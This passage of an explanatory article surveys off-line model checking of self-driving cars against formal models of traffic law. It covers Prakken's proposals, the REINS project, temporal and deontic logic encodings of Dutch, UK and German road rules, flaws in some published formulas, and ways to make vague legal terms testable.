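# Off-line model checking of autonomous systems against a formal model of lawful behaviour

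## What it means to check an autonomous system off-line against the law

Off-line model checking automatically checks, before an autonomous system goes into use, whether anything the system could do would break a stated rule. An engineer writes a formal description of the system and its surroundings, states the rule precisely, and runs a program that searches through every behaviour the description allows. Engineers have long verified ordinary computer systems this way. When the rule comes from the law, the search can show whether a self-driving car would ever drive through a red light, provided the description of the car is accurate. Most of the work on legal rules concerns road traffic.

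Autonomous systems need checking against the law because they now do things that the law regulates when people do them. In his 2016 position paper *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, the computer scientist Henry Prakken mentions cars that have to keep to the traffic rules, care robots that may fail to give a patient medication on time, fridges that order food and so enter into contracts, and weapons that fall under the law of war. No human is acting in these cases, so the legal rules no longer guide a human's conduct, but somebody still has to make sure that the machine complies. This is so whether or not a machine can itself bear legal responsibility, because an owner who remains liable for what a car does has good reason to want to know beforehand what it will do.

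Earlier legal software gives only limited help here. Most of it supported an official or a lawyer, who put the facts into legal terms and could overrule the program's advice. An autonomous system has to decide whether its own next action is lawful, and Prakken expects that in many cases no human will be able to check or override the result. But most situations it meets will be legally mundane. A car can drive from A to B within the traffic rules without having to apportion blame for a collision.

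In a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law, Prakken described one way to verify an autonomous system off-line, that is, before it is in use, by comparing its behaviour with an external model of correct behaviour. This normative model is a formal statement of which behaviour the law requires, forbids or permits. The system itself does not reason with the model, so a car can pass the check without containing any representation of the traffic code.

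Prakken speaks of comparing the system's "actual behaviour" with the normative model, but a car that has not yet gone on the road has no actual behaviour there. A model checker works on a model of the car, or in some cases on its program code. A proof that the model never runs a red light therefore applies to the car only if the model includes everything relevant that the car can do. If the model leaves something out, the proof may be worthless. If it includes behaviour that the real car is incapable of, the harm is smaller, because the checker may raise a false alarm that an engineer has to spend time investigating.

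### A traffic light and a car

A small example shows how the search works. Suppose that a car can be in three positions (approaching a junction, at the stop line, or in the junction) and that the traffic light is either red or green. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, here the car's position and the light's colour, so the example has six states. At each time step, the light may keep its colour or change it. A car approaching the junction drives up to the line. At the line, it goes if the light is green and waits if it is red. From the junction, it drives on towards another junction of the same kind. The states and the possible steps between them make up a transition system. This one has twelve steps, two out of each state, because the current state determines the car's next position but not the light's next colour.

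The checker also needs a property, a precise statement about behaviour that it can prove or refute. A property can misstate the law. For example, a first attempt at the rule against running red lights might be "the car is never in the junction while the light is red". The checker refutes this and returns a counterexample, a step-by-step behaviour that breaks the property. The car approaches and reaches the line on green, then the light turns red as the car enters the junction. This behaviour is lawful because the car crossed the line on green, so the property is wrong.

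A better version concerns the moment of crossing. Engineers usually write such statements in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually":

always ( (at the line and red) → next (not in the junction) )

The rule is that whenever the car is at the line and the light is red, the car is not in the junction one step later. The checker goes through the twelve steps and finds no exception, which proves that no run of this car, however long, breaks the rule.

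If the car's camera lags by one step, the car acts on the colour the light had one step earlier. The model then needs another variable for the remembered colour, which doubles the number of states to twelve. The same property fails. The light turns from green to red as the car reaches the line, and the car, still acting on green, drives into the junction. This time the counterexample exposes a real defect, and the engineer can replay it step by step.

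A car that stops at the line and never moves again would also pass the check. To rule it out, the engineer could require that a car at the line eventually enters the junction. This second property fails even for the car with the good camera. Nothing in the example forces the light to turn green, so the checker returns an endless wait at red as a counterexample. The engineer may then add the assumption that the light turns green again and again, and the property holds. The proof now depends on that assumption, which is part of the environment model, the formal description of what the surroundings can do and what inputs they can send.

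The more familiar way to examine a car is to test it, by running it on a track or in a simulator and observing what happens. Each test shows only one of many possible behaviours. Over twenty steps, even the light in this example can go through more than a million different sequences of colours. The checker doesn't need to run each sequence separately, because they all pass through the same six states, and it covers those states and the steps between them. Real vehicles have vastly more states, which is why the method can require so much computation. Road tests have the advantage of using the real camera and brakes, including anything a modeller would have forgotten.

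Ordinary testing also has a legal weakness. Developers commonly test self-driving cars against "play books", collections of scenarios that the car must be able to handle. Leenes and Lucivero, writing from a legal point of view in 2014, warned that these scenarios may rest on an incomplete or oversimplified understanding of traffic law, and that this is hard to detect because the understanding stays implicit. Model checking at least requires its users to write the rule down. The traffic-light example suggests that they may well get it wrong the first time, but a lawyer can then find the mistake in the written rule.

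A third option is to use a run-time monitor, a program that watches the car as it operates and reports or prevents breaches of a stated property. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that checks compliance on board the vehicle in real time. A monitor checks real events, but only those in the current run.

### Regimentation

Prakken groups off-line checking with an older idea, regimentation, which means designing a system so that unlawful behaviour cannot occur, without the system reasoning about the law. The term comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people act independently and affect one another. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first distinguishing regimentation from regulation in this technical setting. Regimentation forces or precludes certain actions, whereas regulation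 leaves participants able to break the rule, in the hope that they will choose not to. A bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds. Similarly, a manufacturer can build limits into its own car but cannot control the cyclist in front of it.

Jones and Sergot also supplied part of the reason for thinking that a computer could handle law in this way. In a 1993 passage quoted in the paper *Normative Systems*, they held that law and computer systems are, at a suitable level of abstraction, the same kind of thing. *Normative Systems* goes further and treats laws as purely logical statements with a self-contained meaning, leaving political and moral considerations aside. Some such simplification seems unavoidable in writing a normative model. Prakken thinks that it omits most of what matters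 in legal reasoning generally, where judges also draw on precedent, the purpose of a rule and common sense. In his case study, he found Dutch traffic law a comparatively favourable area, because its rules are mostly concrete, fairly few and do not change often.

Transition systems give regimentation an exact meaning. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mark certain states as violations and write the content of a norm in the form

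pre → [a] viol

which means that in any state where the condition *pre* holds, doing action *a* always leads to a violation state. For the car, *pre* is being at the line on red, *a* is driving on, and the state that follows, being in the junction after running a red light, carries the mark. To regiment the norm is to delete every such step from the system, so that the action is simply unavailable when the condition holds. Model checking starts from the other end. The engineer takes a design that already exists and has the checker find out whether any path in it still leads to a marked state.

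Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, explains the technique to readers in AI and law with an example of two trains that run in opposite directions round a circular track and share a narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside, and at each step it moves or stays where it is. This gives the pair nine joint states and four joint actions. If both trains are in the tunnel at once, they crash. The norm forbids either train to stop in the tunnel, and lets the eastbound train enter only if it has been waiting and the westbound train is away. Removing the forbidden steps from the transition diagram leaves no path to the crash. Bench-Capon names MOCHA as a model checker that can confirm this.

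In that example, the checker confirms that the norm works, because the trains do not collide if both obey it. Whether a particular train obeys the norm is a separate question. That question matters for a self-driving car, since the law is already given and the engineer wants to know whether the car obeys it.

Regimentation faces a serious objection. Bench-Capon imagines that the westbound train has broken down in the tunnel, and that its passengers can get out only if the eastbound train breaks the rule and enters, slowly and carefully. A design that made it impossible to break the rule would prevent the rescue. Grossi and colleagues prefer sanctions to regimentation partly because whoever makes a norm cannot foresee all the circumstances in which it will apply. Prakken adds everyday cases, such as driving slightly too fast in a queue of cars that are all doing so, which is illegal but socially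 acceptable. He concludes that autonomous systems should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one consideration among others.

This seems to count more heavily against hard-wired prohibitions than against checking. If checking produces a counterexample in which a car crosses a solid line to pass a stationary lorry, the people responsible can accept the behaviour, or add an exception to the normative model if the law recognises one. They still need a statement of what the law requires to recognise the departure, and Prakken (2017) makes the same point about rule-guided systems.

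### The REINS project

Jan Broersen proposed using model checking on intelligent systems in this way. He led the Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) project at Utrecht University, with a grant from the European Research Council. The project's launch announcement (2014) describes a checking mechanism that would take models of an intelligent system, its environment, and a normative system such as a body of law, and would answer questions about responsibilities, liabilities and risks.

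Broersen set the project three questions. Which logical languages can represent the responsibility of agents who act, interact and act jointly? How can one reason formally about degrees of responsibility and risk, relative to a normative system? How can a computer carry out such checks for complex systems that interact with people? According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, the plan for the third question was to translate the new languages into related ones that already had good model checkers and theorem provers.

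Responsibility is a wider matter than compliance, and Prakken's summary of the proposal, which mentions only the comparison with correct behaviour, leaves much of it out. The difference shows in the logics that the project used. They belong to a family called stit logics, short for "seeing to it that", in which [α]φ means that agent α brings it about that φ is the case. Ramírez Abarca (2025), in *Logics of Responsibility*, a talk that looks back on REINS, defines active causal responsibility as

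[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ

One definition requires that the agent brings φ about and could have brought about the opposite. Further definitions add what the agent knew and intended. Finding that a car ran a red light requires only that it crossed the line while the light was red, but saying who is to blame requires knowing at least what else the car could have done.

REINS promised blueprints for a prototype but did not get as far as a working checker. Partway through, it advertised a research post to work on concrete architectures and systems for responsibility checking. By its closing conference, the project said its goal had evolved into a more general one, understanding the concepts involved in responsibility and the formal models that fit them. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project had reached initial answers and put forward several stit-based languages, but "the programming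 part had to be left to future work". The summary also says that responsibility checking has to look at how a system forms its intentions, which presupposes a symbolic approach to AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and representations. This restricts the approach considerably, because much of a self-driving car's behaviour now comes from machine learning.

Other researchers have since taken up part of the unfinished work. Designers usually describe a system as an automaton, a kind of transition system. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) shows how running the automaton generates a stit model. A model checker can then test whether the designed system has the right obligations. Ramírez Abarca reports later results by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas that connect such logics with the mathematical models used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.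 These results let a designer check, before deployment, whether a learning system's best policy meets a given obligation.

So the method may not need symbolic AI. But "obligation" has a special sense in this work. An agent ought to do whatever all its best available actions have in common, and a numerical measure of value determines which actions are best. The traffic code does not affect these obligations unless someone includes it.

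### Three design approaches and Prakken's doubt

In 2017 Prakken distinguished three ways of designing a vehicle that conforms to the law. In the regimentation approach, designers build the vehicle so that unwanted behaviour is guaranteed not to occur. Prakken placed Broersen's proposal in this category. In the reasoning approach, the vehicle can reason about the lawfulness of its own behaviour. In the training approach, the vehicle learns lawful behaviour implicitly from a large number of cases, and designers rely on empirical testing instead of a guarantee.

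The divisions between these approaches are not strict. REINS pursued two of them, aiming both to adapt model checking and to give intelligent systems some capacity to reason about obligations. A trained vehicle can also be formally checked, if someone can build a suitable model of what it has learned. Prakken argues that all three approaches call for a formal specification of traffic law. What a driver must do often depends on which of several rules takes priority, as when a police officer directs a car out of the lane in which it would otherwise have to stay, and designers cannot reliably work this out by reading one article at a time.

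Prakken wrote in 2016 that as systems become more autonomous, nobody can fully predict their input and behaviour, so that regimentation or advance off-line testing is "impossible or of limited value". The 2017 version adds increasingly complex environments as a cause and replaces testing with off-line model checking. This change matters because a tester has to choose particular inputs, while a model checker can leave them open, like the colour of the light in the example above. In both papers, Prakken uses the claim to motivate a look at the alternatives. Both are conceptual, and neither reports an attempt to check an actual vehicle.

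Calling off-line checking "impossible" would mean that nobody can carry it out on a system of realistic complexity, while calling it "of limited value" would mean that people can do it but learn little about what happens on the road. Which is closer to the truth depends on how well people can write down the legal rules, model the vehicle and its surroundings, and complete the search with a reasonable amount of time and computing power.

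## Translating legal rules into logic

Prakken rejects a normative model that only lists the relevant articles in legal prose for engineers to consult while they design the car, because too much depends on which rule takes priority. The Road Traffic Act ranks above the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations, which contain most of the concrete rules. Within the regulations, traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override both signs and rules. Article 5 of the Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic, which makes it an implicit exception to every rule in the regulations. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court settled a conflict that the legislation had left open, ruling that the duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, takes precedence over every other priority rule.

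An engineer cannot conclude that a piece of driving behaviour is lawful by matching it to a single rule, so Prakken wants the rules in a formal language. Legislators could also use a formal version to test the regulations, for example to check whether the official priority principles resolve every conflict.

### Turning priorities into exceptions

Prakken works through three Dutch rules on choosing a lane:

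- Article 3(1): if a car is on a public road, it must keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: if it is in a motorway traffic jam, it need not keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 82(1): if an authorised official signals to it to do something, it must do that.

In a motorway jam, articles 3(1) and 13 both apply and contradict each other. Article 13 prevails because a specific rule overrides a general one. Article 84 gives official instructions priority over both, so if a police officer waves the car out of the right lane, it must obey. Such reasoning is defeasible, which means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. Researchers in AI and law have developed several logics for defeasible reasoning, and Prakken regards the technical problem as essentially solved.

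Such a logic keeps the formal text close to the statute, but an engineer still has no single rule to link to a part of the design. Prakken therefore proposes that a program translate the prioritised rules into a second version, in which each rule carries its own exceptions:

- 3(1): on a public road, and no exception to 3(1) → must keep right
- Exceptions to 3(1): a motorway jam, or an official's signal not to keep right
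- 13: in a motorway jam, and no exception to 13 → need not keep right
- Exception to 13: an official's signal not to keep right

Translating the rules also requires stating that the listed exceptions are the only ones, because otherwise no one could show that no exception applies. A designer who wants the car to pick the fastest lane in a traffic jam can then link that policy to article 13 and its exceptions.

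The last line of the translation looks like a mistake. An order to leave the right lane does not conflict with article 13, because a car that must leave the lane also need not keep to it. The opposite order does conflict. If an officer directs a car in a jam into the right lane, article 82(1) obliges it to be there, article 13 still releases it from that duty, and no exception removes the contradiction. (If article 13 is a freedom to use any lane, both orders conflict with it, and the list still lacks one exception.) Prakken offers the example only as a sketch, but a person translating by hand can evidently make mistakes with just three rules, which a program that compiled the rules from their priorities would presumably avoid.

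Once the exceptions are explicit, the rules go into temporal logic fairly directly. The main one becomes

always ( (public road and no motorway jam and no order to leave the right lane) → in the right lane )

and each kind of order becomes a property of its own. A realistic version would also allow the car some time to change lanes. Article 13 no longer appears as a separate property. It survives only as an exception to article 3(1), because nobody can break a permission and so there is nothing in it for a checker to refute.

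### Three junction rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes runs, which are endless sequences of states. A system satisfies a formula if all its possible runs do. "Always p" means that p holds now and in every later state, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or in some later state. Rules about junctions also need "until". The formula "p until q" is true if q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that one. So q must hold at some point, and if q holds now, p never has to hold. A variant, "weak until", also accepts runs in which p holds forever and q never does.

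Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, used these operators to translate the first three of the fourteen road junction rules in the UK Highway Code. Rule 170 tells drivers to look all around before emerging from a junction, to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and to wait for a safe gap before they cross or join a road. With the abbreviations spelled out, the formula for when the car may enter is

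always ( (watching and nobody crossing and safe gap) → ((safe gap and nobody crossing) until entering) )

This formula wrongly puts the burden on other road users instead of the car. Once the car is watching and the way is clear, the formula requires the gap to stay open and everybody else to stay off the road until the car enters. A pedestrian who steps out before then breaks the formula, although the car has done nothing wrong. A car that never looks satisfies the formula whatever it does, because the condition before the arrow is never true. The companion formula for giving way has a similar weakness, because it obliges the car to give way only when it is watching and somebody is crossing.

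A better version makes the car's own entry the condition:

always ( entering → (watching and safe gap and nobody crossing) )

Here "entering" is true at the moment the car moves into the junction. The formula forbids the car from entering without looking or without a gap, but never requires it to enter.

Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and to wait for a safe gap before moving off. Alves and colleagues write it as

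stop sign → always ( stopped until (safe gap and (safe gap until entering)) )

Because "always" stands outside "until", the requirement applies afresh in every state, so the car must keep entering the junction forever. A car that stops at the sign, waits for a gap, crosses and drives home violates the formula. A worse problem is that the car never needs to stop if the road is empty. There is already a safe gap that will last until the car enters, so the part after the first "until" is true at once. A car that circled endlessly through the junction on an empty road without stopping at the sign would satisfy the formula.

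Two formulas seem to capture the rule better:

always ( (arriving and stop sign) → (not entering, weak until stopped) )

always ( (entering and stop sign) → safe gap )

If "stopped" means stationary behind the line, the first formula forbids the car to enter before it has stopped. Weak until is the right operator because a car that turns back or waits forever in traffic has not ignored the sign.

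Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction marked with broken white lines. The printed formula is

always ( (on the road and entering) and ((broken line or give-way sign) → give way) )

The first "and" outside the brackets makes entering part of the requirement, so the car would have to be entering a junction at every moment of every run. The accompanying description in words makes clear that entering was meant as a condition. The repair is to move it in front of the arrow:

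always ( (on the road and entering and (broken line or give-way sign)) → give way )

"Give way" must then mean entering without getting in the way of main-road traffic. If it meant waiting, no car could ever enter lawfully.

These do not look like printing errors, since *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, 2021) repeats all the formulas unchanged. They do not seem to have affected the verification either, because the properties that *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* lists as checked are separate and simpler. One, which places the "if" correctly, is that whenever a road user is crossing the junction, the car has not entered it.

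Some of the errors are easier for an engineer to notice than others. A checker would refute the formula for rule 172 in the first state of almost any model, which would prompt someone to inspect the formula. The formula for rule 170 is more dangerous because a reckless car passes it, and nobody would have a reason to recheck the formula after a pass.

### Permissions, and duties that follow a breach

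Alves, Dennis and Fisher give an earlier formula for rule 170 in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*. They explain in words that the car may enter at some time, but the formula ends in "eventually entering", which turns the permission into a prediction that the car will enter.

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that temporal logic might not be suitable for real norms at all. His example is an invented privacy act modelled on Australian legislation. The first section forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected information before looking at it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

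Suppose a company collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the offence of collecting personal information, but does not mean the company ever had permission to collect it. The company therefore had no right to collect the medical information either, and that violation is not excused.

Governatori tries to express these rules in temporal logic and meets two obstacles. The first is the excuse, which only matters once somebody has broken another rule. If the prohibition is "always not collecting", then the condition "the prohibition holds and the company collects" contradicts itself, so the duty to destroy could never arise. He therefore adds a new operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula (not collecting) ⊗ (destroying) is true if the company never collects, or if it collects at some point and destroys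 at that point or later.

The second obstacle is permission. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. Similarly, something eventually happens when it is not always absent. Governatori represents prohibitions with "always" and therefore represents permissions with "eventually". The third section of the act then becomes two formulas: if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information, and if it eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information. The company in the example collected both, so its behaviour satisfies the entire set of formulas, although it broke the law.

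Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this result discredits the translation and not the logic. That something is permitted does not mean that it will happen. They leave permissions out as separate statements and describe directly which runs break the act:

eventually ( no court order and (medical collection or (personal collection and not eventually destruction)) )

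The company's run meets this description at its first step, because it collects medical information without an order. A second formula is true of runs in which the company collects personal information illegally but always destroys it afterwards, and a third is true of runs with no breach. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three. Alechina and colleagues add that a real act would set a time limit for the destruction, and that "not read until destroyed" would be closer to the legal defence.

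The reply seems right for off-line checking. A checker has to identify unlawful runs, and ordinary temporal logic can specify which runs those are. It can also distinguish excused breaches from full compliance, if the engineer checks for them separately. This matters in traffic too, where a driver who has hit a parked car still has to stop and leave a name. If the model ended the run at the collision, checking it could not show whether the car does so.

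The reply does not answer the whole objection. Alechina and colleagues could write short formulas because the situations had already been sorted into lawful, excused and unlawful ones, and most of the legal reasoning is in that sorting. Somebody had to recognize that being excused is different from having permission, and that this difference also applies to medical information. A careful reader can do this by hand for three sections, but doing it for an entire traffic code is the same task as Prakken's compilation. Temporal logic can express the result but does not help to find it. In the abstract of a later talk, Governatori still maintains that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the expected legal outcome.

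### Other languages for the normative model

Deontic logic is the obvious alternative, because an obligation in it can exist without anybody fulfilling it. The standard version has well-known trouble with duties that follow a breach, however. In an example that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. With O for "it ought to be that", the usual translation is

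O(go), O(go → tell), not go → O(not tell), not go

The first two formulas together yield O(tell), and the last two yield O(not tell). Standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory obligations, so this ordinary set of statements becomes inconsistent. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) explains this problem and proposes a different logic. Logicians are still proposing remedies. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) combines obligations with default rules and lets a rule yield an obligation only if the obligation is consistent with the facts.

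Checking a car's behaviour may not require deontic operators. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff rejected deontic logic because they considered it better suited to proving that one legal statement follows from others. They wanted a specification that a vehicle's behaviour either meets or fails. They also rejected the simple if-then rules of earlier legal software, which would have had to take notions such as "overtaking" as given. Instead they used higher-order logic, a very expressive language in which they could define such notions from positions, speeds and lanes.

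Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, as Rizaldi and Althoff summarise it, a car should drive in the rightmost lane if possible, except when overtaking. They define overtaking as beginning when the corner of the car first touches the lane divider, with another vehicle in front, and ending when the car is completely back in its original lane, with that vehicle behind. Whether a car is overtaking at a given moment therefore depends on what happens later, and a car that pulls out and then drops back was never overtaking. Rizaldi and Althoff apply their rules to recorded behaviour, where the outcome is known. They treat the rule about emergency vehicles as a rule about other rules, because it exempts those vehicles from all of them except the one against causing damage.

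A normative model can also mark parts of the transition system as forbidden without using formulas, as Grossi and colleagues do with violation states. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz's "social laws" forbid artificial agents from taking certain actions in certain states, while Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot divided the states themselves into permitted and forbidden ones. However, the current state may not contain all the information needed to apply the law. At a junction where the first car to arrive goes first, a snapshot of the waiting cars does not show which one arrived first.

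Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that norms are limited in what they can achieve if they depend only on the system's current state. In their example, a producer can supply one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking for the same goods. If a fixed norm forbids serving one of them when both are asking, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may still happen to serve the same customer every time. The remedy is to give the norms a memory of their own, in this case a marker for whose turn it is, which changes as the system runs. The checker then searches the combinations of system states and marker positions. A marker could also record that a car has broken a rule and now has a duty to make amends.

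Designing norms is harder in the worst case when they have memory. Finding a fixed set of norms that achieves a given objective is NP-complete, while finding a set with memory is EXPTIME-complete. For traffic, the legislature has already written the norms, so memory only makes the model to be searched larger.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey, finds nearly all of these languages in use for road rules. Several of the projects it describes use extensions of temporal logic, either with explicit time limits (metric temporal logic) or with a numerical measure of the margin by which a vehicle meets or breaks a rule (signal temporal logic). The survey also describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that a car that cannot satisfy all of them breaks the least important one. This differs from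 the priorities in the Dutch example. In that example, a driver who leaves the right lane on a police officer's orders has broken no rule, because article 3(1) did not apply. Under a rulebook, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a collision has still broken the rule about the line, and whether the law excuses this is a separate matter. A normative model that confused the two kinds of ranking could treat a manufacturer's preferences as legal exceptions.

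Temporal logic seems the best final form for model checking in most cases, because the tools accept it directly. But it is a poor language for the first draft. A draft in a defeasible logic can follow the statute article by article, so a lawyer can compare the two. When Parliament amends an article, the engineer can change the corresponding rule and recompile into temporal logic, instead of searching the formulas for every part that depends on that article.

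### Rules about space

All the junction formulas above treat "safe gap" as a single symbol that is either true or false. Temporal logic can place the gap before or after other events, but it cannot describe the gap as a certain length of free road in front of the car. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves therefore turned to a spatial logic, in which formulas describe what lies next to what. For example, a formula can describe a car with a free stretch shorter than some distance d in front of it and a junction beyond that. They added traffic signs and human road users to the logic. The underlying map has lanes but no pavements, so a pedestrian has to be a static object that is either on the crossing or absent, and the logic cannot describe somebody about to step off the kerb. Vaz Alves and Schwammberger later moved to timed automata, transition systems with clocks, so that existing model checkers could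 handle the rules.

Two languages from 2026 combine space and time more closely. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide a motorway into a grid of cells. Their logic has the usual temporal operators, four operators for looking one cell to the front, back, left or right, and a way of giving names to vehicles and cells. Collision avoidance is then short:

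always @own ( not other )

This means that the other vehicle is never in the same cell as one's own vehicle. Naming a cell allows a formula to refer back to where a car was one step earlier, as the formula for following another vehicle does. At each step, the car either moves forward one cell, into a cell that the other vehicle does not occupy, or stays where it was with the other vehicle directly ahead. The logic can also describe pulling out round an obstacle, crossing where one road has priority, overtaking, and joining a platoon. It has no term for speed, only for cells moved per step, so it can express a legal distance that grows with speed only coarsely.

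The accompanying program is meant for off-line use, such as generating test cases. It searches for sequences of traffic situations that satisfy a formula, so users can find violations by entering the negation of a rule. It takes assumptions about how vehicles move, but not the design of a particular car. The search space grows very quickly. Two vehicles on a nine-cell grid can produce about 43 million four-step sequences. Restricting each vehicle to plausible moves helped a great deal, and the program then handled a single lane of eighteen cells in about 20 seconds. A plain search reached the ten-minute limit on the larger examples.

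*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) measures lanes in metres instead of using a grid. Vehicles have speeds and accelerations, and a rule refers to the zones of road that a vehicle occupies or could reach within a given time. The main example is a rule that a car must stay at least two seconds away from colliding with the vehicle in front. A car is travelling at 5 metres per second, and its front is five metres from a fork in its lane. In the left branch, the next vehicle is also moving at 5 metres per second, so the gap stays constant. In the right branch, the next vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, and the gap of 5.5 metres would close in about 1.8 seconds. The program therefore finds the left branch lawful under the rule and the right branch unlawful. If the car slows to 2 metres per second, it does not reach the fork within two seconds, and there is no violation.

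A formula with one symbol for "vehicle in front" would have missed this, because which vehicle is in front depends on what the car does next. The checks are also fast, taking roughly 23 to 61 microseconds each with up to fifty surrounding vehicles. This speed depends on considering different choices only for one's own car and assuming that every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that the verdicts hold only under this assumption. The rules are written in the programming language Haskell, so a lawyer would need help to read them.

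Both languages can describe a gap far better than a single symbol can, but neither determines how large a gap must be to count as legally safe.

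## Giving vague legal terms a testable meaning

German law requires drivers to keep a safe distance but sets no fixed figure for it. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues therefore had to define "safe" in terms that a program can compute from positions and speeds. The same problem arises somewhere in every normative model because legal terms have open texture, which means that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to new cases.

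### Where the text runs out

Traffic law is fairly precise by legal standards, since drivers have to coordinate quickly. The main exception in Dutch law is article 5, which bans endangering or impeding traffic. The more concrete regulations also contain some vague terms, though the vagueness is milder. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which presumably means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

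Engineers tend to judge traffic law more harshly than lawyers do. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls the rules "fuzzy and not well defined". A lawyer can accept a rule if people nearly always know what to do, but a checker needs a rule that gives an answer in every state.

Britain's standard is equally open-ended. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which courts apply case by case. The Act also treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but gives no figure for "acceptably". In June 2025 the Department for Transport began collecting evidence on what the principles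 should contain, and the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. Because "careful and competent" describes a general level of driving, proving that a car follows particular rules could help show that it meets the standard but would not be sufficient.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues suggest in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that laws are vague because courts often have to decide with little evidence. Autonomous cars record their surroundings, so precise rules become workable. Prakken argues that legislators also choose general terms because they cannot foresee all the circumstances in which a law will apply, a problem that better recordings do not solve. If he is right, any fixed numerical threshold will give the wrong answer in some situation that nobody foresaw.

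### A policy for compliance

Prakken argues that a car needs only a policy for complying with a vague legal term, not the term's full meaning. Such a policy is a testable constraint that keeps the car's behaviour lawful. He suggests that industry and government could develop these constraints together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle liability among themselves. He expects less from court decisions, because Dutch case law on accidents is too varied to yield clear rules, although individual cases can serve as test situations.

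Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff define such a policy for yellow lights in Germany in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. A car must stop if it can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²). A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/2b, which at 50 km/h and 4 m/s² is about 24 metres, ignoring reaction time. A car further away than that when the light changes must stop, and a closer one may drive on. Although what a driver can reasonably be expected to do surely also depends on ice or on a lorry close behind, the policy gives an answer in every state.

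A proof based on a policy also holds for the law if everything the policy allows is lawful. The policy may also forbid some lawful behaviour, which makes the car more cautious than the law requires. Whether the cautious reading of a vague term is broad or narrow depends on the term's role in the rule. In article 5, "danger" triggers a prohibition, so the cautious reading is broad. Another Dutch rule lets drivers sound the horn only to avert danger. The cautious reading there is narrow, because a broad one would let the car sound its horn in almost any situation. The same word may therefore need two different thresholds.

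"Traffic jam" also needs a narrow definition where it releases drivers from a duty, as it does in the Dutch rule on keeping right. For German motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and their co-authors count a car as in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at no more than 10 km/h. Using this definition for the Dutch rule but raising the speed threshold to 30 km/h would widen the exception, and the checker might then pass a car that breaks the law.

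A plausible definition can still give the wrong result. For the rule that a car should drive in the rightmost lane if possible, Rizaldi and Althoff slide the car's outline sideways into each lane and pick the rightmost lane in which it overlaps no other vehicle. Suppose a car in the middle lane is beside a gap between two lorries, and the gap is barely longer than the car. Unless the car is overtaking, the definition requires it to be in that gap, even though no sensible reading of "if possible" does.

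Rizaldi and Keinholz's team had a similar difficulty with time. German law tells an overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which they first translated as

always ( merging ↔ safe to return )

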